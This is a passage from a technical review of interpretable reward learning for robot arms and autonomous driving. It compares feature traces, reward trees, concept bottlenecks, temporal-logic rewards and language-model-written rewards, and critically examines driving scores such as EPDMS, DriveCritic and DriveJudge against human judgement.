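Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, ask a person to demonstrate a single feature with feature traces, which are movements that begin at the feature's highest value and lower it throughout until it reaches its lowest. To teach a robot arm about closeness to a laptop, the person holds the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. In a simulator, a passenger could teach a car about crowding cyclists by placing the car right beside a cyclist and dragging it away.

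The person never has to assign the feature a numerical value. Each state in a trace should have a higher feature value than any later state. The program trains a neural network to give this order a high probability under the logistic choice model, with feature values in place of rewards. Traces in the experiments averaged 31 states. A trace of that length contains 465 pairs, so ten such traces give the network 4,650 ordered pairs.

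The order alone does not put different traces on a common scale, so one might run from 10 to 6 and another from 3 to 0. The program therefore also pushes the probability towards one half for any two starting states and for any two end states, which makes the two values equal. A person who wants to start halfway down the scale can enter a percentage. After training, the program normalises the feature so that its weight is comparable with the others, then learns the weights from ordinary demonstrations or corrections.

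An expert tested this with six features on a real seven-joint arm. Four traces were enough to teach distance to the table or to the laptop. The hardest feature penalised passing above two objects and, to a lesser extent, between them. After ten traces, the network had learned only that feature's general shape.

Bobu and colleagues then compared the method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the whole reward from demonstrations. In one experiment, the robot had two features and lacked a third. Both methods could use those two features, and the demonstrations were about twice as long as the traces. The reward learned with traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data tested (p < 0.0001).

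In another experiment, the robot started with no features, and the true reward depended on one, two or three. The trace method used up to ten traces per feature and at most three demonstrations, while the comparison method used up to 30 demonstrations. The trace method again learned a more accurate reward overall. It produced significantly better movements only in the tasks with two or three features, because both methods did well on the single-feature task.

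Twelve novices with technical backgrounds taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. When the robot lacked only one feature, learning it from a novice still led to a better reward than deep inverse reinforcement learning, but the advantage disappeared when all the features came from novices. Deep inverse reinforcement learning had better data, however, because its demonstrations came from an expert moving the real arm.

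A person can read the name and weight of each taught feature and plot its values. But the network may have learned something other than what the teacher meant by the name, if both changed along the same traces. When Bobu and colleagues trained on the arm's positions and orientations together, the network picked up accidental correlations, so they restricted each feature to one kind of input. In the cyclist example, dragging the car away from the cyclist also moves it away from the kerb. If every trace does this, the network could learn distance from the kerb under the name "crowding cyclists". Traces with cyclists at different distances from the kerb would separate crowding from distance to the kerb.

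Some features are also hard to trace. Bobu and colleagues suggest that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort, and that sudden limits would be cumbersome to teach. Their participants taught features that the researchers had described to them, but a dissatisfied passenger would first have to work out which feature was missing.

### Learning without named features

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses a neural network to score the robot's states directly, without predefined features. The program turns every kind of human input into comparisons. For a demonstration, it makes slightly deformed copies of the movement and trains the network to score the original higher. For a correction, it trains the network to score the corrected movement above both the segment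 it replaced and deformed copies of the correction. The program trains three such networks and chooses comparison queries for which they confidently predict different answers.

Fifteen people each taught a robot arm this way, using two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. The process took about ten minutes. On all three tasks, the method had significantly lower regret than two of the three baselines, and on one task it beat all three. None of the baselines used predefined features either, so the study shows that a neural reward can learn simple tasks from six inputs, but not how it compares with a feature-based reward.

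For that comparison, Mehta and Losey used ten simulated people, a real robot arm and three tasks with two relevant features each. When the robot had both features, Bobu and colleagues' method matched the neural reward on one task and beat it on the other two. When one or both features were missing, the neural reward ended with lower regret on all three tasks, even though the simulated people gave Bobu and colleagues' method ten extra traces for each missing feature.

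This appears to contradict the earlier result, but the experiments differed in two important ways. Bobu and colleagues' network learned only from demonstrations, while Mehta and Losey's also learned from corrections, which target the robot's latest mistakes. Bobu and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the reward over 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the training data. Mehta and Losey measured how well the robot performed the task it was taught, which it can do well even if its learned reward is wrong elsewhere. The wider measure is more relevant to a car because it often drives on new roads.

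Missing features hurt the feature-based method most. A neural reward does not need a complete list of features, but nobody can tell what it rewards from its thousands of weights. Mehta and Losey's network can take known features as extra inputs, but this does not make its output easier to explain.

### Reward trees

A reward tree sorts each moment of a drive with a series of yes-or-no tests and gives every resulting group its own reward. Here is a made-up one for driving:

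```
Gap under 2 seconds?
├── yes: Speed over 25 m/s?
│        ├── yes: −2.0
│        └── no:  −0.5
└── no:  +1.0
```

Suppose a ten-second drive has six seconds with a long gap, three with a short gap at low speed and one with a short gap at high speed. Its score is 6 × 1.0 − 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 2.0, or 2.5. The reward is still linear, with the seconds spent in each group, or leaf, as features and the leaf rewards as weights. The program learns where to draw the boundaries between leaves, so every learned feature comes with a rule that can serve as its name. Unlike a weighted sum of gap and speed, the tree can penalise a short gap more heavily at high speed.

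*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) fits such trees to comparisons in stages. The program first uses the comparisons to estimate a score for each trajectory. It then divides that score evenly among the trajectory's moments and sets each leaf's reward to the average over the moments that fall in it. To grow the tree, it adds the test that best separates high-scoring moments from low-scoring ones. Finally, it removes tests to find the best balance between accuracy and size, using a penalty on the number of leaves.

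For example, two ten-second drives might have scores of 10 and −10, or 1 and −1 per second. The better drive has a short gap for one second and the worse drive for eight. The short-gap leaf then averages (1 − 8)/9, or −0.78, and the long-gap leaf averages (9 − 2)/11, or 0.64. These values are sensible here, but the method credits everything that happens during a good drive, including things unrelated to why the person liked it.

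This caused problems in a test where 62 people compared trajectories from four simulated tasks. The program learned good rewards for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum. It failed in a maze and in a task called RoboCar, in which a car has to reach a goal. The car trained on the learned reward sometimes reached the goal and sometimes drove straight ahead with the goal behind it.

The tree had only eight leaves, and Bewley and Lecue could read the mistake from it:

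| Situation | Reward per time step |
|---|---|
| Very close to the goal | 0.61 |
| Fairly close to the goal | 0.05 |
| Farther away, in a narrow corridor, with the goal behind and to one side | 0.25 |
| Farther away, in the corridor, with the goal ahead | −0.05 |
| Farther away, outside the corridor | −0.46 or −0.57 |

A 200-step episode spent driving away from the goal but within a narrow corridor earned about 51 points. One in which the car reached the goal and stayed very close for 104 steps earned about 63. The difference was small because the program wrongly learned that being in the corridor was part of what people liked. In the recorded data, the car always started facing right, so it reached goals on the right more easily, and most successful drives stayed in the corridor.

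A neural network could have learned the same false preference. The tree's advantage is that the fault appears as a line that makes no sense, which suggests varying the car's starting direction or rebalancing the data. However, Bewley and Lecue read this tree after the car had failed, and they did not test whether someone unfamiliar with the method could have spotted the problem beforehand.

Being able to read the tree also helped with the spacecraft. When one person gave feedback while the program was learning, the first tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the craft crashed. Bewley and Lecue then spread the same number of answers over more of the training. The new tree penalised descending faster than a certain speed, and the craft landed softly.

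### Trees against neural networks in flight

*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) compares trees with neural networks on three simulated tasks for a fast jet. In Follow, the jet has to turn onto the path of another aircraft and stay with it. In Chase, it has to pursue an erratically moving aircraft without flying too low itself. In Land, it has to approach a runway. The researchers chose 30 features, such as distance, altitude and roll angle, with the help of engineers experienced in aerospace simulation and control.

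Bewley and colleagues used formulas in place of pilots to generate the comparisons. For each task, they used a hidden reward to compare 1,000 pairs drawn from 200 flights, without errors in the main experiment. They then trained a tree or a network on the answers, used a planner to fly according to the learned reward, and scored the flights with the hidden one. The table shows the median performance loss over ten runs, where 0 per cent means flying as well as with the hidden reward and 100 per cent means flying at random.

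| Task | Neural network | Tree, new splitting rule | Tree, old splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.0% | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| Chase | −3.0% | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| Land | 1.4% | 5.0% | 6.2% |

(A negative loss means that the planner did slightly better with the learned reward than with the hidden one, perhaps because the learned reward gave it better guidance along the way.)

The old rule added tests that separated high scores from low ones, while the new rule adds the test that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted. This change closed more than half of the gap between the tree and the network in Follow and Chase, and a quarter of it in Land. Much of the original gap therefore came from how the program searched for a tree, and a better search might narrow the gap further.

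The trees had about 20 leaves, few enough to print on a page. In Chase, the best tree captured the altitude limit, and the jet broke it in only 8 of 500 flights. Bewley and colleagues also traced the low reward for flying under the limit to 49 comparisons between flights that did so and flights in the neighbouring leaf. The flight that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf was preferred every time. An engineer who doubts a leaf's reward can check the comparisons behind it in the same way, which is much harder with a neural network.

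The same tree also visibly failed to capture part of the hidden reward, which favoured a distance of 20 from the other aircraft. The tree's lowest test on distance was at 43.3, so it gave distances of 20 and 40 the same reward unless other tests separated them.

All trees have difficulty with gradual changes because each leaf assigns a single reward. If a reward falls steadily as distance increases from 0 to 100 metres and the tree divides that range into five equal leaves, an aircraft gets the same reward at 39 metres as at 21. This may explain why trees did worst in Follow, where the hidden reward was a weighted sum of three features. A linear reward could have represented it exactly and would have been at least as easy to read.

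Performance fell significantly only after the share of wrong answers reached about 20 per cent, and in most of the harder conditions it fell no more for the trees than for the networks. However, no pilot took part, and each hidden reward used only features from the list of 30. The experiment therefore measures how much performance is lost by using a tree instead of a network when no feature is missing, but a passenger's preferences may depend on features that aren't on the list.

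### Concept bottlenecks

Trees need features that the system can already measure. If the input is a camera image or a long recording, a concept bottleneck can supply these features. One network uses the input to predict scores for named concepts such as "brakes smoothly" or "leaves room for cyclists". A second part of the model, often a weighted sum, computes the reward from those scores alone. The planner by Chen and colleagues has a similar structure, with a network that estimates named scores for safety, comfort and progress from images.

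To train the concept network, people have to label examples for each concept, which takes far more work than comparing drives. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, reduce this work with active querying, requesting the concept labels with the highest expected information gain. Comparison queries are selected the same way. They report that their method learned the concepts faster without making preference predictions less accurate.

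They tested it on UltraFeedback, a collection of language-model responses rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. GPT-4, another language model, gave the ratings, and a written answer is very different from a drive. The result supports the method of choosing labels but is little evidence that a concept network could recognise considerate driving.

The main weakness of the design is leakage, in which a concept score carries information about something other than the concept it is named after. Suppose a passenger dislikes driving near lorries, and the model has a concept for smoothness but none for lorries. If two drives are equally smooth but only one passes a lorry, the network can give the drive without the lorry a smoothness score of 0.9 and the other 0.7. Both drives are still labelled correctly if any score above 0.5 counts as "smooth". But with a weight of 5 on smoothness,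 their rewards differ by 1, and the model correctly predicts that the passenger will probably prefer the drive without the lorry.

Ordinary training can lead the network to hide information about the lorry in the smoothness score. If both the labels and the choices are trained with cross-entropy loss, lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the loss on the concept label by 0.25, because the prediction is less confident, but reduces the loss on the comparison by 0.38. The total loss therefore falls if the two count equally. The passenger then sees a high weight on smoothness, and an engineer who improves the car's braking won't know why the complaints continue.

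There are ways to limit leakage, each with a drawback:

- Training the concept network on labels alone, before fitting the reward, removes the incentive to hide information in the scores. Some can still leak, because the exact score may vary with the scene.
- Rounding each concept to yes or no leaves room for only one bit, but it also discards the difference between fairly smooth and very smooth.
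- Adding an unnamed score gives the extra information a place of its own. The named concepts then have less to hide, but the model has an unexplained part, like the fifth feature that Katz and colleagues added.

An engineer can check for leakage by changing one thing at a time in a simulated scene. If adding a lorry changes the smoothness score while the car's motion stays the same, the score measures more than smoothness. Checking the accuracy of the concept labels would not reveal the leakage, since both labels in the example were correct.

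### Rewards written in temporal logic

A reward can also start from rules that an engineer writes in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time, such as "the gap to the pedestrian always stays above 2 metres" or "the car eventually stops before the line". Each statement has a margin, which is positive if the drive satisfies it and negative if it breaks it. For the pedestrian rule, the margin is the smallest gap during the drive minus 2 metres. When a drive has to satisfy several statements, the overall margin is the smallest of the individual margins.

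Weighted signal temporal logic multiplies the margins by positive weights, which a program can learn from comparisons. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) does this by searching for weights that give each preferred drive a higher weighted margin than the rejected one.

In a made-up example of how the weights work, the rules at a pedestrian crossing require a gap of more than 2 metres and a speed below 5 m/s.

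| Drive | Gap margin | Speed margin | Score with weights 1 and 3 | Score with weights 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wide gap, faster | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B: narrower gap, slower | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C: too close, slow | −0.5 | 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Drive A scores higher than drive B under one set of weights and lower under the other. Drive C scores below zero under both, and would under any positive weights, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. Personalisation can therefore reorder the drives that obey the rules but can never make a drive that breaks them look acceptable. A linear reward doesn't guarantee this, since enough comfort can make up for too small a gap.

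The weights are easy to misread. In this version, a weight of 3 on speed makes the speed margin matter less, because the weighted margin is larger and so less likely to be the smallest. A passenger would probably assume the opposite. Some definitions of the weighted logic rescale the margins so that a higher weight means greater importance.

Karagulle and colleagues tested the method in a pilot study with people, using simulated drives at a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. It captured preferences about as well as existing methods and clearly outperformed them when safety was also considered. Both scenarios have clear traffic rules, which suits the method well. It can learn how much each part of a formula matters, but it cannot add a part that the engineer left out. The guarantee also covers only the rules written into the formulas, and people do not apply every driving rule the same way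 in every situation.

### Reward functions as code

Language models can write the reward function as a short program. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) uses one to produce a population of reward functions, then trains a driving policy on each with reinforcement learning. People watch and compare the resulting behaviour and comment on what they liked or disliked. The language model then changes or combines the most successful reward functions, and the cycle repeats. Hazra and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving, a walking humanoid and a robotic hand, and report that it outperformed other leading methods of designing rewards.

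This design lets people influence the form of the reward as well as its weights. If viewers complain that the car brakes too late, the language model can add a term for braking distance that nobody had listed as a feature. The result might look like this made-up line:

```
reward = progress - 0.5 * jerk - 10 * (gap < 2)
```

Here jerk measures how abruptly the acceleration changes, and the last term subtracts 10 whenever the gap is under 2 metres. An engineer can test the line on made-up situations before any car uses it. The penalty doesn't apply to a gap of 2.1 metres, even at 30 m/s, which is probably a mistake.

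The evolution would not necessarily remove that mistake, because people choose between behaviours and may never read the code. Two reward functions can produce identical videos on an open road but different ones in a traffic jam. Someone has to read or test the code to find the difference, and this gets harder as each round adds terms. The method also has to train a new policy for every candidate, so ten candidates in each of seven rounds would mean 70 training runs. This makes it better suited to designing a driving style for many people than to adjusting one for a single passenger.

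### Whether interpretability has to cost accuracy

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability where none exists. She writes that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts.

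She gives two reasons to expect this more widely. First, if many different models fit a set of data almost equally well, at least one of them is probably simple enough to understand. Second, people who can read a model notice and correct errors in their data, which makes the next model more accurate. RoboCar illustrates the second reason, since the tree revealed that the recorded drives were lopsided.

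In reward learning, readable models lost little or no performance when the features were good, which fits her argument. With 30 suitable features, trees performed between about 4 and 12 percentage points worse than neural networks, and part of that loss came from the search for the tree. In Mehta and Losey's experiment, simulated people taught a linear reward at least as well as a neural one when the robot knew every relevant feature.

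Restricting a reward model to readable features hurts performance much more when some features are missing. The neural reward beat the feature-based one on all three of Mehta and Losey's tasks, and a learned feature improved predictions for nearly every driver in the study by Katz and colleagues. These results do not refute Rudin, whose claim concerns data with meaningful features, but somebody has to find those features first. The driver study used only four hand-coded features, so it cannot show whether a longer list of readable features would have done as well as the network.

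Her argument about many well-fitting models also has to be applied carefully when the model is a reward. A passenger answers few questions, so many reward functions will fit the answers, and a simple one is probably among them. But two functions that fit every recorded answer can still give the highest reward to different trajectories, so the planner's choice can depend on which function it uses. In Follow and Land, the trees trained with the new rule reproduced the recorded comparisons more accurately than the networks did, but the jet flew worse with the trees.

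A test of Rudin's claim for cars would therefore have to compare how the cars drive as well as how accurately each reward predicts passengers' answers. Researchers could fit a linear reward, a tree and a network to the same passengers' answers, using the same long list of features, and then let the passengers ride with each without knowing which one was in use. If the passengers could not tell the interpretable rewards from the network, there would be little reason to use the network, since nobody can check its reward.

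## How interpretable driving scores compare with human judgement

Testing rewards on passengers takes a working car and many rides, so it is easier to show people planned or recorded drives and check whether an interpretable score agrees with their judgement. Researchers have done this with the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which rates drives in NAVSIM v2, a public benchmark of real traffic scenes. Engineers set its weights, so it does not describe any particular passenger's preferences, but it has the same parts as an interpretable reward.

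### A score built from named rules

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, calculate EPDMS from nine rules applied to a simulated four-second drive. Four of the rules multiply the score, and the other five form a weighted average:

EPDMS = collision × area × direction × lights × (5·time to collision + 5·progress + 2·lane + 2·history comfort + 2·extended comfort) / 16

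| Rule | What it checks | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The car causes no collision | 0, ½ or 1 |
| Drivable area | The car stays on the drivable surface | 0 or 1 |
| Direction | The car keeps out of oncoming lanes | 0, ½ or 1 |
| Traffic lights | The car does not run a red light | 0 or 1 |
| Time to collision | No collision is imminent | 0 or 1 |
| Progress | How far the car gets along its route | 0 to 1 |
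| Lane keeping | The car stays near the centre of its lane | 0 or 1 |
| History comfort | The drive is smooth and continues smoothly from the car's past motion | 0 or 1 |
| Extended comfort | The drive is consistent with the plan made a moment earlier | 0 or 1 |

A drive that runs a red light scores zero however comfortable it is. Among the averaged rules, a high score on one can offset a low score on another. Failing the lane rule lowers the average by 2/16, or 0.125, as much as a 0.4 drop in the progress score.

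The lane rule fails a drive if the car is more than 0.5 metres from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), the rule does not apply at intersections. A car 0.6 metres off centre passes after 1.9 seconds and fails after 2.1, whether it is drifting or leaving room for a cyclist. Progress is the distance covered divided by the distance a rule-based planner would cover in the same scene, capped at 1.

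Cao and colleagues tested the method on 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.89 between its scores and those from a simulator that needs more computation, in which the planner keeps reacting as the scene develops. That comparison left out the lane, traffic-light and extended-comfort rules because the simulator did not support them. It also compared one set of written rules with another, so it did not test whether people would agree with either.

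### Where people and the score disagree

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) first scored the human drives recorded in NAVSIM. Because the drivers were trained, a score that matched expert judgement should have been close to 1. The average was 0.92 on the training scenes and 0.90 on the test scenes. Slower progress accounts for roughly 0.04 of the 0.10 shortfall on the test scenes, traffic lights for 0.03, and lane keeping and comfort for about 0.015 each.

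Some of those drives may contain real mistakes. But when Song and colleagues inspected scenes with low lane or progress scores, they often found drivers moving over to pass something or slowing down for a good reason. They built a test from such scenes. Each question pairs the human drive with one from a fixed library of trajectories, and both drives score perfectly on every rule except lane keeping and progress.

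| What differs | Pairs | Human drive preferred |
|---|---|---|
| One drive keeps its lane, the other makes more progress | 663 | 608 (91.7%) |
| Progress only | 503 | 304 (60.4%) |

In the first group, the human driver was sometimes the one who left the lane and sometimes the one who stayed in it. Song and colleagues included both cases so that a program could not succeed by always choosing the drive that left its lane.

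EPDMS agreed with the preferred drive in 41.4 per cent of the pairs, less often than random guessing would. This result is weak evidence about ordinary traffic, because the researchers picked pairs on which they expected the score to fail. For example, the human drive was always the slower one in the progress-only pairs. EPDMS always ranks the faster drive higher when everything else is equal, so it could match the preference only in the 199 pairs where the human drive was not preferred.

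The human judgements all came from the main author, who labelled the whole test set using a guideline that the team refined along the way and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether a second person would agree.

The researchers also trained a vision-language model, a large neural network that takes images and text as input and outputs text, to choose the better of two drives. It is given views from three cameras, a map with both trajectories, the car's speed and acceleration, and the lane and progress scores. It writes out some reasoning before giving its choice.

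| Method | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 without extra training | 55.2% |
| Neural classifier trained on the same task | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |
| Always choosing the human drive | 78.2% |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from the counts above, since 608 and 304 add up to 912 of the 1,166 pairs. DriveCritic could not apply this rule directly, because its input did not identify the human drive. But it may have learned to recognise human drives, because Song and colleagues automatically labelled the human drive as better in the lane-keeping training pairs, and the alternative always came from the library. A model could do well on these pairs by detecting which trajectory looks recorded, without learning why the driver moved over.

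Pairs in which neither drive is a recording would test this, as would pairs of human drives from similar scenes. DriveCritic's answers also depended on the order of the two drives, which should be irrelevant. When the researchers swapped the order, DriveCritic chose the same drive only 81.8 per cent of the time.

### Excusing what the human driver did

NAVSIM already has a simpler way to account for context. If the human driver in a scene scored zero on a rule, a filter sets the planner's score on that rule to 1. Cao and colleagues give the example of a driver who briefly enters the opposite lane to get around an obstacle.

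Song and colleagues appear to have left this filter out. Their printed formula does not include it, and the human drives averaged only 0.87 to 0.90 on lane keeping, although a human drive compared with itself could never fail the lane rule if the filter were applied. In every pair where the human driver left the lane to make progress, the filter would have removed the lane penalty and given the human drive the higher score. The 41.4 per cent result therefore probably understates how well EPDMS performs when used as intended. The filter would hardly help with the progress-only pairs, because a driver who just slows down does not score zero on progress.

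Cao and colleagues warn that the filter can hide real failures, since human drivers also make mistakes. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* that, with certain versions of the numerical software, the step that simulates a planned path could send it kilometres off the road. The same thing happened to the recorded human drive, which then failed the rules on drivable area, direction and lane keeping in almost every scene, so the filter excused nearly all planners' failures on those rules.

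As a result, a program that drove straight ahead with no information about other road users scored 79.6 out of 100, compared with 74.0 for the human drives. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty step, the blind program scored 13.3 and the human drives 88.9. In another test on 450 scenes, they kept the filter and replaced only the faulty calculation, and the blind program again came last.

The separate rule scores helped locate the fault because they showed which failures the filter had turned into passes. But nobody could have predicted the fault from the formula, even though the formula is readable. Even without this fault, EPDMS figures from different papers are not always comparable. *DriveFuture* (2026), for example, marks results from before a correction to the filter with an asterisk.

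A car on the road cannot use the filter, because it has no recording of how a person drove through the scene it is about to enter. It would need to work out from the scene itself which rules to relax.

### Letting a model select the rules

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to label each of seven rules "Useful" or "Questionable" for a driving scene, based on camera images and an overhead map. Fixed formulas then calculate scores for the useful rules, and the program combines them.

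Suppose a stopped car blocks the lane. Drive A leaves its lane to pass, and drive B waits behind. Four rules count equally:

| | Lane | Progress | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Average of all four | Average without lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive A: passes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Drive B: waits | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.83 |

With all four rules, B wins. Without the lane rule, A wins. B's score also falls, although the drive has not changed, because progress now makes up a third of the average instead of a quarter. (With the real EPDMS weights, A would win even with the lane rule, by 0.875 to 0.84. But B would win if its progress were 0.7.)

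The selection works like the "wet gap" in the earlier example, except that a neural network supplies the context, as a one or a zero for each rule. An engineer could write an exception for a stopped car by hand, applying the lane rule only when no stationary vehicle is ahead. Writing exceptions for roadworks, police signals and everything else a camera might show would be much harder.

To train the model, Sun and colleagues searched a public collection of over 300,000 driving clips for moments when human driving scored badly on the rules. People watched the clips and judged whether the driving followed reasonable practice in the circumstances. This produced 33,577 two-second samples, of which 15.3 per cent showed unreasonable driving. The samples came from 10,732 longer segments, so many are not independent.

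The program inferred which rules applied from people's answers rather than from direct labels. If people called a drive reasonable but it scored below a set threshold on a rule, the program marked that rule as irrelevant to the scene. If they called the drive unreasonable, the program kept all the rules as relevant. After training on these labels, the model went through a round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded it when the resulting scores correctly ranked pairs of drives from the DriveCritic data.

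### What the classifier's result means

Sun and colleagues tested several methods on 1,083 samples, of which 23.3 per cent were unreasonable. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen reasonable drive scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one. Random scores give 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
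| EPDMS | 57.7 |
| Simple classifier trained on the same labels | 58.4 |
| Trained vision-language model that scores the drive directly | 68.7 |
| DriveJudge, 2 billion parameters | 78.0 |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 78.9 |

The classifier is harder to understand than EPDMS and learned from thousands of human judgements, but it did not clearly match people's judgement better. Its lead was 0.7 points, well within the sampling error of about two points for a test of this size. This suggests that giving up named rules does not always improve accuracy.

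The classifier is a weak example of an opaque model, though, because it learns only a weighted sum of image features from a network trained for other purposes. The vision-language model that scored drives directly is stronger, and beat EPDMS by 11 points without using any rules. Adding the rules gained another nine points. Sun and colleagues attribute this gain to the rules complementing the model, since vision-language models are good at recognising a building site but poor at judging whether a car is 0.4 or 0.6 metres off centre.

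The best method is also more readable than the second best, so these results do not fit a simple trade-off between readability and agreement with human judgement. Combining rules with a large model does not guarantee a good result, though. Before training, a vision-language model that selected rules reached only 56.1, slightly below EPDMS with every rule switched on, and the improvement came from training on human labels.

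The test favours DriveJudge in some ways. Like the DriveCritic pairs, it consists of scenes where human driving had scored badly on the rules, which put EPDMS at a disadvantage. All the drives were also human, whereas a planner's reward has to score drives that no person would produce. DriveJudge's results are also less impressive in accuracy than in AUC. The larger model was right about 84 per cent of the time at its best threshold, while calling every drive reasonable would be right 76.7 per cent of the time.

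In more ordinary traffic, the two scores rank planners in nearly the same order. Sun and colleagues rated eight planners on NAVSIM's standard test scenes. DriveJudge scored all eight higher than EPDMS did, but only the third- and fourth-place planners swapped positions. The choice of rules seems to matter mainly in unusual scenes, which are also where passengers are likely to notice a mistake.

### Whether a safety rule can be switched off

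The main formula in the DriveJudge paper is a weighted average of all the selected rules, including the one on collisions. With seven equally weighted rules, a drive that caused a crash but was otherwise perfect would score 6/7, or 0.86. An appendix gives the full formula, which is safer. It multiplies the score by a factor for each of the rules on collisions, drivable area and direction:

factor = g·s + (1 − g)

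Here s is the drive's score on the rule, and g is 1 if the model selected the rule and 0 if it did not. For a crash with s = 0, the factor is 0 when the rule is on, so the whole score is zero. When the rule is off, the factor is 1 and the crash has no effect:

| Collision rule | Simplified formula | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| On | 0.86 | 0 |
| Off | 1 | 1 |

So a safety rule can be switched off. The model is instructed that the rules on collisions and time to collision "should always be critical", but the formula does not enforce this. The training labels even contradict this instruction, because the program marks the collision rule as irrelevant whenever a drive that people called reasonable scored below 0.9 on it. These low scores probably come from errors in the recorded positions of other cars, since few people would call a real crash reasonable, but the model may still learn from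 them that the collision rule is sometimes optional.

An engineer could fix g at 1 for the collision rules and let the model choose only among the others. Faulty position data would then cause some false alarms, which might be a nuisance in a benchmark. But when a car is choosing its next move, a false alarm is usually much less harmful than ignoring a crash.

The seven rules also include none for traffic lights, although the labelled examples include a driver who runs a red light. If that drive is smooth and stays in its lane, it can score 1 whichever rules the model selects, because selecting rules can remove a penalty but cannot add a missing feature. In Sun and colleagues' results, the scores disagreed with the human answers for 6.2 per cent of the samples even when the program used those answers to decide which rules applied. The program had already switched off the rules that reasonable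 drives broke, so most of these samples were probably unreasonable drives that broke none of the seven rules.

DriveJudge is therefore only partly interpretable. A reader can see which rules counted and check each rule's score, but the model outputs only seven labels, without reasons. If it drops the lane rule, a reader can't tell from the labels whether the stopped car or something else in the picture caused this. An engineer could check with the same kind of test used for leakage, by removing the stopped car from the scene and seeing whether the model applies the lane rule again. The picture also shows the planned trajectory, so the model could select different rules for two drives through the same scene, and their scores would then not be comparable.

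### Estimating the scores or collecting ratings

In DriveJudge, a neural network selects the rules, and formulas measure the drive. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does roughly the opposite. Its vision-language model estimates the scores from a front camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation command and the planned trajectory. A fixed formula can then combine the scores. This method can score drives where no map or exact positions of other cars are available.

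The model produces seven named scores with a written explanation. Its training labels for collisions, drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort come from NAVSIM's rules. The sixth score, for following the navigation command, depends on how far the drive ends up to the side of the human one. For the seventh, legality, a larger vision-language model assigned labels of 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise.

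None of these labels records what people prefer, so the test results show how well the model imitates rules and another model. On 5,000 samples, it was right about collisions 80.6 per cent of the time and about the drivable area 81.2 per cent. Its progress estimates were off by 0.23 on average, more than the smallest difference in the DriveCritic pairs. It matched 97.6 per cent of the legality labels, but violations were rare in the data, so a model that called every drive legal would also do well.

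DriveReward's scores are a network's estimates, like those of the camera-based planner described earlier, whereas an engineer can trace a collision in EPDMS to the moment when two outlines overlap. Chen and colleagues also used DriveReward to choose the best of four planned drives. Always picking the best one would have raised the average score on NAVSIM's older, simpler scale from 90.3 to 93.0, but DriveReward's choices raised it only to 90.5.

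Waymo's rater feedback score is based on human judgement instead of rules. Song and colleagues write that experts look at a scene and provide three reference trajectories with different scores. A planner's drive then gets a score based on the closest reference. In the example of the stopped car, raters might give 9 to passing slowly, 7 to waiting and 2 to passing fast. The score reflects anything the raters noticed, including things that no rule covers, and more than one way of driving can score well.

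Song and colleagues object that these ratings are expensive to collect and hard to interpret, because without a public scoring guide nobody knows what separates a 7 from an 8. The ratings show which reference was closest but not what the raters liked about it. Each rating also applies only to its own scene, so a car in a new scene has no rated references to compare its plans with. A learned model could generalise from the ratings, but its score would be as hard to interpret as any other neural reward.

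### Reasonable driving and personal taste

All of these methods are meant to judge driving by a shared standard. Song and colleagues want to capture how experienced drivers balance safety, progress and social norms, and Sun and colleagues asked whether a drive was reasonable. A passenger's reward has to represent that person's own preferences, because people can prefer different drives through the same scene even when all of them are reasonable, as passengers did in the simulator study by Basu, Yang and colleagues.

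One person gave all the answers, so the 60.4 per cent in the progress-only pairs does not measure how much people disagree. It reflects only that this person preferred the slower drive in some scenes and the faster one in others.

Sun and colleagues also tested DriveJudge on the DriveCritic pairs, after removing those they considered ambiguous, which left 862 of the 1,166. In their example of an ambiguous pair, one car creeps forward and the other stays still. On the remaining pairs, DriveJudge agreed with the labels 82.8 per cent of the time, DriveCritic 76.3 per cent and EPDMS 56.5 per cent. Choosing the drive closest to the human one matched the labels 70.5 per cent of the time.

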